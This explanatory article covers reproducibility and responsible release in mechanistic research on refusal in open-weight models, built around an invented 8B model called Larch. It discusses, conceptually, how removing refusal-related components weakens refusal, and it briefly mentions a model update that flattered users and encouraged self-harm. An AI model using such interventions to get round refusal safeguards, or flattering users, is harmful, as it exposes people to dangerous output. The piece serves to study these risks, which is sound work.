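# Reproducible and safe mechanistic safety research on open language models

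## What these experiments do and why they carry risk

Mechanistic safety research looks inside a language model to find what produces safety-relevant behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request. Researchers record the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, change some of them, and observe how the reply changes. This requires access to the model's trained parameters, or weights, so researchers outside the companies that build models rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

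Researchers who run these experiments must disclose everything they did so that others can check their results. But what they publish must not help anyone get harmful answers from a model, so they may have to withhold some of the same material.

The word "mechanistic" has caused confusion. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) count four uses, two of them technical. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals. The narrow sense requires a causal claim that some internal part helps produce the behaviour. Safety researchers mostly want the causal claim, because a component that only correlates with refusal may be useless for predicting when refusal will fail.

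### From text to the next token

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues report in *PatchLens* (2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention, which consists of several parallel units called heads, carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones and never backwards. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector h at one position after layer l is

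h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) is the contribution of attention and m(l) that of the MLP. These internal vectors are activations, and the running sum across the layers is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give this additive structure as a main reason why the architecture lends itself to analysis: one can split the state at any layer into the contributions of single components.

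After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then normalises the scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution. The software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs. After a dangerous request, the tokens that open a refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot" become likely, and researchers want to know which part of the computation makes them likely.

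### The tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the model's activations, such as whether a text is in French or whether a request is harmful. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. Probing yields only correlations, however, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the information, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues emphasise in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024).

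A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent one concept. They often compute it by averaging the activations over texts that contain the concept and subtracting the average over texts that do not.

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another. Lincroft and colleagues give an example in which the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to carry the difference in this context. If the output stays the same, the relevant information lies elsewhere.

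A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. Rai and colleagues describe a circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated text. Once "Mr Dursley" has occurred and the text again reaches "Mr D", one head has already stored the information that "urs" followed "D", and the other uses it to make "urs" the likely next token. (Circuits can be unstable, and a fresh analysis may not recover the same one.)

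Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers address this with sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that convert an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then reconstruct the activation from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises non-zero entries, in the hope that each entry will represent one concept a person can name.

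*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to study a network with these tools. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart, propose a function for each part and test the proposals. In concept-based work, they start with a human concept and search for the parts that correspond to it. Refusal research often starts with the concept, so it depends on prompts that separate refusal from everything else happening in the model at the same time.

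### Why refusal research uses harmful prompts

Developers train chat models in several rounds to carry out harmless requests and decline harmful ones. The trained models still answer some harmful requests, and they also refuse some harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. For example, a model might refuse "How to kill the lights in my room?" because of the word "kill", although the request is harmless.

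A researcher can learn little from one refused request, because the model's activations also reflect the request's topic, length, language and phrasing. Researchers therefore run many harmful and many harmless requests and subtract the average activations for one set from those for the other. This removes what the two sets have in common and leaves the difference in harmfulness, along with any other differences between the sets.

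There is a further ambiguity, since the harmful requests are mostly also the refused ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, addressed it with three open-weight chat models of seven to eight billion parameters. They computed the mean activation of refused harmful requests, μ(RH), and of accepted harmless ones, μ(AH), and gave every other request a score based on cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way:

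s = cos(h, μ(RH)) − cos(h, μ(AH)).

A positive score means that a request is nearer to the refused harmful group. Harmless requests that a model refused and harmful ones that it answered were informative because they separated harmfulness from refusal. These cases grouped mainly by harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, and by refusal at the last token of the whole input, after the closing markers of the chat format. Earlier work had often treated harmfulness and refusal as one signal.

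Zhao and colleagues set the dividing line at zero but concede that the true boundary may lie elsewhere, and Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that influences refusal may not be the only representation of it. Still, the design shows why harmful prompts are hard to do without. The separation depended partly on harmful requests that the models had answered, and a list of those requests would also be useful to someone looking for harmful answers.

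### From question to release

In an invented example, a small university team works on Larch, an open-weight chat model with eight billion parameters. The team believes it has found six attention heads in the middle layers that become active when Larch refuses a request.

The team wants to know whether the heads help produce the refusal or merely respond to dangerous vocabulary. It fixes the model version and assembles two hundred harmful and two hundred harmless prompts. It measures each head's output on every prompt and records whether Larch refused, perhaps by searching the replies for stock apologies, as Zhao and colleagues did. It then intervenes by copying the heads' activations from a refused request into the run of a harmless one, and checks whether Larch now refuses that too. It compares the effect with that of other, randomly chosen heads, and finally decides what to release.

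At worst, the intervention described so far makes the model refuse needlessly. It can show that the heads are sufficient for refusal, but not whether refusal depends on them. To test that, the team would have to remove the heads' contribution. If its hypothesis is right, doing so will weaken the model's refusal, so the experiment carries risk whatever the team intends.

| Step | What another team needs in order to check the work | What safety may call for withholding |
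|---|---|---|
| Question | The hypothesis, and whether the team fixed it before seeing the data | Usually nothing |
| Model | The exact weights, chat format and software versions | Any altered copy with weakened refusal |
| Prompts | Every prompt, its source and the rule for selecting it | Harmful prompts, above all those that the model answered |
| Measurement | Layers, token positions, the replies and the rule for counting a refusal | Replies with harmful content |
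| Intervention | The components changed, the replacement values and the code | Code or vectors that work directly against refusal |
| Analysis | All runs, including failures, with thresholds and statistics | Results per prompt that single out the answered requests |
| Release | Paper, data and code, with a note of anything missing | Any of the items above |

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) collects warnings that patching results depend on the choice of the two prompts, on how large a part of the model the researcher replaces, and on the measure of the effect. If a researcher reports only that "we patched the relevant heads", a second team would have to guess all three. If that team then got a different result, it couldn't tell whether the original finding was wrong or it had guessed incorrectly.

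For the Larch team, reproducibility and safety conflict over whether to share the prompts and the intervention. Outsiders need the harmful prompts to rule out that the heads respond to some word many of the prompts share, and they need the exact intervention to confirm the causal claim. But a reader who has both has a working procedure for influencing refusal in a model that anyone can download. Replacing harmful prompts with harmless ones, called proxy prompts, would remove part of the difficulty wherever they led to the same conclusion.

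Published work handles the problem in different ways. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its techniques could be used to suppress refusal, and lists using existing public datasets as one of its mitigations. Reusing public data avoids circulating new harmful text but doesn't address the intervention, which the paper identifies as the source of the danger. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a study of refusals in biosecurity, requires a signed attestation for access to its most sensitive tier of content. It openly publishes what ordinary testing of the model's behaviour would reveal anyway, and recommends that anyone who finds a new exploitable mechanism coordinate disclosure with the developer.

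Standard paperwork does little to establish whether research data are safe to release. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) includes a checklist question about whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The paper answers no, on the ground that data about the behaviour of attention heads are unlikely to be misused. That is reasonable for most heads, but the same answer would be much harder for the Larch team to defend, although their data also describe attention heads. They would first have to determine which of their files are exploit material, meaning material someone could use directly to obtain harmful behaviour.

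### What open weights change

Open weights make outside checking possible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, points out that some interpretability research needs direct access to parameters, which an online interface does not give. It adds that no one can repeat the training from the weights without the training data and code. This hardly matters for an experiment on a finished model, because every team that downloads the same version of Larch has the same weights, and a given head in a given layer will be the same in ten years' time. The company behind a closed model can change or retire it, leaving researchers unable to test earlier findings on the original.

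The same permanence makes safety problems harder to fix. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. After outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) regards as a significant barrier for casual users, but motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. Developers can publish a corrected version, but they cannot make anyone install it.

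Software security researchers commonly report a flaw privately, wait for the repair and then publish, but this is less effective when a model's weights are open. If the Larch team reports the heads it found to the developer, the developer can change the next release, but every existing copy of the old one stays as it was. Waiting still helps users who update, but not against someone who deliberately keeps the old version. The risk may also extend beyond Larch, because malicious actors may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

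However, publishing a mechanism finding may add very little risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that users can already disable the external safeguards of open-weight models and tamper with the models at will. On this view, a publication should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. This is a good reason not to treat every diagram of a refusal circuit as dangerous, but it does not justify publishing everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk from model releases can add up, and the same could be true of a series of papers that each make misuse a little easier.

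Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining such models takes substantial computing power and skill. Larch has less of this protection because it is smaller. Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments, on models of about its size, on graphics processors with 40 gigabytes of memory. A malicious reader could do little with a paper's statement that some middle-layer heads take part in refusal, but could use an altered copy of Larch with almost no further work. If the team posted such a copy and later changed its mind, it could delete its own upload but not the copies other people had already downloaded.

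## Running the same experiment again

A second team can check the Larch finding by rerunning the original team's files or by designing a new experiment on the same question. The two checks support different conclusions, and scientists have used the words for them in opposite senses.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, adopted the opposite usage in 2016. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two words to match other fields, without changing the papers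 themselves. "Results Replicated" in the file of a 2018 computing paper may therefore still mean that someone confirmed the results using the original author's materials.

In current usage, the original Larch team repeats its result if it runs its own code again and finds the same six heads. Another team reproduces the result if it finds those heads using the original prompts, code and weights. It replicates the result if it writes new prompts, and preferably new code, and also finds that these heads contribute to refusal. A team that rewrites the code but keeps the prompts has done something between reproduction and replication, and should say so.

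A successful reproduction shows that the result did not depend on an unreported feature of the original team's computer. It doesn't show that the conclusion is right, because a mistake in the code will produce the same wrong answer on any computer. Reusing the prompts also can't reveal whether the attention heads merely respond to a word the prompts share. Testing that requires new prompts. However, replications are hard to interpret when the methods differ too much. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about one mechanism. A third study later found both partly correct, but the first two could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

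Withholding harmful prompts mainly obstructs reproduction, since a replicating team can write its own.

Neither check requires identical numbers. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) calls for agreement within a tolerance acceptable for the type of experiment, and differences should not change the paper's main claims. For Larch, a sensible standard would be to find the same heads and a similar effect on the refusal rate. Requiring four hundred identical replies would make little sense, for reasons explained below.

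### What the second team needs to know

The second team needs the model's revision identifier as well as its name, because a developer can upload corrected files under the same name. Without the identifier, the team will download whatever version is current. It also needs to know whether and how the first team quantized the weights, which means storing each one with fewer bits to save memory, often eight or four instead of sixteen. Quantization rounds the weights, and different methods round them differently, so a team that unknowingly uses a quantized copy is studying a slightly different model. Numerical precision, the number format the computer uses for arithmetic, affects every activation even when the stored weights are the same.

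The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. If one team's tokenizer adds a marker at the start of the text and the other's does not, every later token moves by one position. To process prompts of different lengths together, the software pads the shorter ones with blank tokens. If it puts these at the end, a team that reads "the last token" may be reading a blank. *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a guide from the makers of the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, warns that such settings vary even between models with the same architecture.

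Chat models also use a template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends. If a team leaves it out, the model may continue the request as if it were part of a document, and the team will learn little about how the chat model replies. Some templates insert a system prompt, a general instruction placed before the user's request. In a 2025 study discussed below, Yuan and colleagues list a format for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that opens with a message telling the model that it is Qwen and "a helpful assistant", while their format for two DeepSeek models has no such message. If researchers report "no system prompt", readers can't tell whether they removed the default message or just didn't write their own. The safest record is the list of token numbers that the model received.

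Layer numbers are ambiguous too. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which most researchers use to load open-weight models, numbers a model's internal states from zero, but state 0 is the input to the first layer. "Layer 15" may therefore mean the output of the fifteenth layer or, if the researcher counts layers from zero, of the sixteenth. Similarly, "the last token" could mean the last token of the user's instruction or of the whole input. Zhao and colleagues' results differed between the two, so a team that chose the wrong one could miss a real effect.

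Library versions matter even when the code runs without an error. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that from version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned their activations directly instead of inside a container, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code that took the first item from the container to get the activations for all prompts would now get the activations for the first prompt only.

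Decoding settings determine how the software chooses each token and when it stops. They don't affect the activations on the prompt itself, which the model computes before it writes anything, but they can change which requests count as refused. For example, if the software stops after ten tokens, a refusal may be cut off before its apology appears. If another model grades the replies, its version and settings also belong in the record, because graders can be inconsistent. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one grader gave mixed labels to identical replies for 9 of 154 prompts.

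### Why greedy decoding can give different replies

Software can choose the next token at random, according to the probabilities, or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. Fixing the random seed makes random choices repeatable. Greedy decoding involves no random choices, but rounding often causes the same prompt to produce different replies, even with a fixed seed.

BF16, a common 16-bit number format, uses 7 bits for the digits after the leading 1, compared with 10 in FP16 and 23 in the 32-bit format FP32. Between 1 and 2, BF16 numbers are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to about 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds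 back to 1, and so does the result of then adding 0.0027. In FP32, both orders give the same answer.

A model computes sums with thousands of terms, and the software picks an order of addition that suits the hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once. When the software processes many prompts together (a large batch), each core can do whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts at the end. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The type and number of GPUs can have the same effect.

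Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to thread scheduling, meaning which parallel process finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, disputes this in its September 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It points out that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication a thousand times with identical results, and that running a language model normally involves no operation whose order depends on which core finishes first. It attributes the change instead to batch size, which varies because a server processes whatever requests arrive together. The repeated multiplication is good evidence for this explanation. If scheduling were the cause, no record of settings could guarantee the same output, but if Thinking Machines Lab is right, the Larch team can repeat its runs exactly on its own machine by fixing the hardware, the software and the batches.

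A tiny rounding difference changes the visible output only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. Under another configuration, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent, so the software appended "have" instead, which could change the rest of the reply.

### How large the differences are

Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the company used code that keeps the order of addition the same at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, this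 code took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies, against 26 seconds for the standard software. The code also gives different results on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tries to remove this limitation by restricting all arithmetic to one standardised operation.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models of seven to eight billion parameters in twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. Below are some of their results for greedy decoding on AIME'24, a set of 30 mathematics problems.

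| Model | Standard deviation of accuracy, BF16 | Same, FP32 | Standard deviation of reply length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0 | 119 tokens |

The DeepSeek model writes long chains of reasoning, so near-ties have many chances to occur, and with only 30 problems, a single answer changes accuracy by over three points. The other two models are a better guide to a chat model like Larch. On a set of 500 problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy varied by only about one point in BF16, although over 90 per cent of its replies diverged at some point, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32.

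A larger batch doesn't always change a model's reply more than a smaller one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B in five batch settings. In a batch of 8, the reply diverged at token 58 from the one produced when the prompt ran alone, while the replies in batches of 32 and 128 matched the one produced alone. One prompt is too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result means a team can't assume its own batch size is harmless because another one was.

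*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) gives a more direct measurement for refusal. Rerunning the same model under the same conditions reproduced only 12 to 58 per cent of replies exactly, and 1.0 to 4.3 per cent of the refusal verdicts flipped. The flips nearly cancelled out, so a refusal rate would hardly move. But the Larch team uses its 400 labels to sort activations into groups, and at the same rates 4 to 17 of those labels would change. If only fifteen harmful requests were answered in the first run, a few changed labels could noticeably alter that group's average. The team can measure how many of its labels change by running all prompts at two batch sizes with everything else fixed. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) uses the same design, in which any change in the output must come from how the software serves the prompts.

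Yuan and colleagues recommend either sampling many replies and reporting averages with error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Larch's eight billion parameters would need 32 gigabytes instead of 16, which still fits on a 40-gigabyte GPU. For larger models, Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the weights in 16 bits but computing in FP32. This used 34 per cent less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4 per cent.

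Activations on a fixed prompt are easier to reproduce than generated replies, because one changed word in a reply can alter the words after it. To study activations during a reply, a second team should feed the saved text of the original reply back into the model. If the team generates a new reply instead, the two teams may compare activations for different sentences.

### When the library changes the model

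Interpretability libraries let researchers read and replace activations without writing their own code for each model. Until recently, TransformerLens did this by rebuilding every supported model in its own code, so the same experiment would run on all of them. Any difference between the rebuilt model and the original could introduce an error.

By default it also rewrote the weights on loading. For example, it subtracted the average from the matrix that converts the final vector into token scores. This shifts all scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the scores no longer match the original model's. Another adjustment changed the vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the rewritten weights for purposes such as measuring how much a component contributes to a token's score, and the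 raw weights for comparing outputs with the original model. Two competent teams can therefore get different activations from the same copy of Larch.

NNsight avoids the rebuilding by running the Hugging Face version of the model and letting the researcher intervene while it runs. But Hugging Face gives equivalent parts different names in different models, and its updates can break existing experiments. nnterp, which Dumas built on top of NNsight, gives the parts uniform names and runs several tests whenever it loads a model. These check that each layer's output has the expected shape, that attention weights add up to one, and that interventions actually affect the output. The tests caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the day it appeared. Dumas describes them as sanity checks rather than guarantees, and they could not detect that the Larch team had picked the wrong token.

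TransformerLens has since adopted a similar approach. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced that the new loading method wraps the Hugging Face model and keeps the raw weights unless the user asks for the old processing. Existing code still runs through a compatibility layer. If researchers report only that they "used TransformerLens", readers therefore can't tell which implementation and which weights produced the numbers.

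If two libraries still disagree, the researcher needs to work out whether the cause is rounding or a bug. According to TransformerLens, differences between its version of a model and Hugging Face's are typically below 0.00005 in FP32, and anything from 0.0001 upwards is suspicious. In BF16, differences of up to 0.01 are normal. A more reliable test is to run both versions in 64-bit precision. Rounding differences then shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, whereas differences caused by a bug stay the same size. Faster implementations of attention also add small differences, and nnterp has to use a slower one when a researcher wants to read the attention weights.

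### A run record for Larch

The values in the record below are invented. Its last row lets a second team test its set-up on harmless prompts before it requests or handles any harmful ones. The checksum, a short code computed from a file, doesn't reveal the harmful prompts but lets the team confirm later that it has received the right ones. The record includes the seed because the original team drew its comparison heads at random.

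| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | Larch-8B-Chat, revision 4e1c9a7, not quantized |
| Precision | FP32 |
| Tokenizer | From the same revision; one start marker; padding on the left |
| Chat template | From the same revision; token numbers saved for every prompt |
| System prompt | None; default message removed |
| Prompts | 200 harmful and 200 harmless; file checksum 9b27e03f |
| Software | PyTorch 2.8.0, Transformers 4.57.1, NNsight 0.8.4; raw weights; standard (slow) attention |
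| Location | Outputs of six heads, listed by layer and head number, both counted from 0 |
| Token position | Last token of the whole input, after the template's closing markers |
| Decoding | Greedy, at most 200 tokens |
| Refusal rule | List of stock apologies, version 2 |
| Hardware | One NVIDIA A100 GPU, 40 gigabytes |
| Batches | 8 prompts each, in the order of the file |
| Seed | 17, for drawing the comparison heads |
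| Reference values | Activations of the six heads on ten harmless prompts; largest difference between batch sizes 1, 8 and 32: 0.00004 |

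## Whether the same mechanism is found again

With the run record, a second team can recompute the activations of Larch's six heads almost exactly. But the team can't learn from the record whether two hundred other harmful prompts, or a different but equally reasonable setting, would have led to the same heads. This uncertainty would remain even if every run repeated perfectly, with no rounding differences, because the original team used one of many possible samples of prompts and chose one way of analysing it.

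Researchers have mostly studied whether the same mechanism is found again on circuits for simple language tasks, which have a right answer and need no harmful prompts. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". In subject-verb agreement, it must choose the verb form that matches a singular or plural noun. In Greater-Than, the prompt contains a year and the model must produce a later one.

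### A circuit as an estimate

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like a percentage in a poll. Producing the estimate takes three steps.

The researcher first measures how much one connection matters on one prompt. Such a connection, called an edge, carries the output of one component to another. Using activation patching, the researcher compares a normal run on a prompt x with one in which the edge's value comes from an altered prompt x′, for example one with different names. The score of edge e is the difference between the two outputs:

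S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)).

Here M(x) is the value that the edge carries on prompt x, and Y is a measure of the output, such as the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Ben". Next, the researcher averages the edge's scores over a sample of n prompts:

Ŝ(e) = (1/n) · Σ S(e, xᵢ, xᵢ′).

Finally, a selection rule turns the averages into a circuit, for example by keeping the 200 edges whose averages are furthest from zero.

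The coefficient of variation (CV) expresses how much a quantity varies relative to its size. It is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean:

CV = σ / |μ|.

An edge with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on three prompts has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.5. Méloux and colleagues often found about this much variation when they exactly measured the edges of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use as a test case.

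Exact measurement is slow because it takes two runs for every edge on every prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by one common count, so 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs. Most researchers therefore use approximations such as edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if an activation changed slightly. With EAP, the CV often exceeded 1.

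Averaging removes much of this noise. If an edge's CV is 1, its average over 1,000 independent prompts will typically be off by only about 3 per cent. But the selection rule keeps only the top 200 edges, so small differences can determine which ones are included. If the edges ranked 180th to 220th have nearly equal averages, a new sample will reorder them and change which ones are in the top 200.

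### How far two circuits overlap

The Jaccard index divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that occur in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. Suppose two circuits have 200 edges each and share 16. Together they contain 200 + 200 − 16 = 384 different edges, so the index is 16/384, or about 0.04. This is well above chance, since two random sets of 200 edges from GPT-2 small would share about one edge, giving an index of 0.003.

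Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits for all three tasks in GPT-2 small and in two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. To imitate the effect of using a different sample, they made 100 bootstrap samples of the original dataset and repeated the whole search on each. A bootstrap sample has as many prompts as the original dataset, drawn from it at random, with each prompt put back after it is drawn. On average, it leaves out about 37 per cent of the original prompts and repeats some of the others. In separate experiments, they drew new datasets of the same kind or paraphrased the prompts. The table gives averages over models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

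| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | CV of the Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.335 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.132 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.131 | 0.150 |

For two circuits of 200 edges, an index of 0.561 would mean about 144 shared edges, and 0.799 about 178.

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with the sample, while the general mechanism stays the same when the wording changes. However, they did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, so the averages cover different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. They also found more variation in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which is a bad sign for Larch, since it is several times larger than the Llama models. Training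 the model to follow instructions made little difference.

Changing the settings had a larger effect than changing the prompts. For Greater-Than in the instruction-following Llama model, one search summed each edge's scores over the prompts and used average activations as replacement values. Another used the median score and activations from the altered prompts. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared three, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. Because the circuits differed in size, the index could have been at most 0.36 (10/28), even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of prompts, so this test gave almost no reason to prefer either.

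On IOI the index fell to 0.071, but that result deserves less weight because a careful researcher would have rejected both circuits. They had nine and six edges, and each gave a different answer from the model on more than two thirds of prompts.

### A tentative threshold

Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers report a circuit as stable only if the mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They call this a tentative suggestion and want other researchers to discuss how to set a principled threshold. Their own average, 0.561, is well below 0.8.

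The index counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a stable core may fail because its other edges change. Very small circuits also fail easily. If the Larch team repeats its search and finds five of the six heads again plus one new one, the index is 5/7, or 0.71. Two random selections of 90 per cent of a model's edges overlap by about 0.82, so very large circuits pass easily. Researchers should therefore report the circuit's size and the overlap between random circuits of the same size.

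A stable result can also be wrong. If Larch's heads merely respond to a word that the harmful prompts share, the bootstrap samples will contain that word too, and the same heads will turn up each time.

Some later work has found more stable circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested a method called CEAP on four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, it drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. CEAP's circuits overlapped more across samples than those of EAP-IG, a common EAP variant, and reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well, so at least part of the instability comes from the search method. It also found that different sentence templates activate different circuits. If this holds for refusal, the Larch team should analyse requests phrased as questions separately from those phrased as commands.

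*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models of up to four billion parameters. Random sets of edges did not restore the models' performance on the task. The overlap figures come from only three samples per model, far fewer than Méloux and colleagues recommend, but they show that circuits can be stable in models larger than GPT-2 small.

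### Fixing the analysis in advance, or varying it

When many settings are defensible, a researcher can try several and publish the one with the clearest result without being dishonest. They may sincerely conclude from a messy circuit that the threshold was wrong, even though they would never have questioned it if the circuit had been tidy.

To pre-register a study, the researcher writes down the hypothesis, the settings and the criteria for success, and publishes them with a timestamp before running the main experiment. Readers can then tell which analyses the researcher planned and which came later. A pre-registered study may still use only one method, and another reasonable method might lead to a different conclusion.

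In a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, the researcher lists the defensible options for each analysis choice, runs every combination and reports how often the conclusion changes. Mahale (2026) combined this with pre-registration in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a study of indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Mahale registered the plan before the main run, drafted one abstract for each possible outcome, and logged and dated every deviation from the plan.

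The study varied seven choices: the search objective, the replacement value for a removed edge, the method of altering the prompts, the metric for judging a circuit, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed used to select them. Mahale took every option from a published implementation. One of the seven search objectives crashed in the library's code, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold rule. The other 7,561 produced a result.

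A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of claim a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems work. The program classified each circuit by whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers and by roughly how many components it involved, which gave nine possible claims.

The flip rate is the probability that two different analyses, picked at random, yield different claims. If N analyses produce claims and n_c of them produce claim c, it is

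F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

Suppose ten analyses split 5, 3 and 2 among three claims. The sum is 5·4 + 3·2 + 2·1 = 28, and N(N − 1) is 90, so F = 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since 14 of the 45 pairs agree and 31 differ.

Mahale found the following flip rates. The last column gives the rates for randomly chosen edges, with the same circuit sizes.

| Analyses compared | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
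|---|---|---|
| All | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Those with the same metric | 59.4% | – |
| Those with the same circuit size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Those with the same circuit size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% | 38.2% |

Standardising the metric reduced the flip rate more than standardising any of the other six choices, none of which reduced it by more than about three percentage points. Only 41 per cent of the analyses resulted in the most common claim, that a circuit with many components lay mainly in the early layers. In another 28 per cent, the claim was that a circuit with few components lay in the late layers.

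Circuit size explains much of this disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and all those with at least 5,000 edges, more than a third of the total, led to the same claim. Size also distorts the comparison with random circuits. Those with 1,000 edges or more touch every component of the model and always produce the same claim, which makes random circuits look more stable overall than discovered ones. But among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones were more stable.

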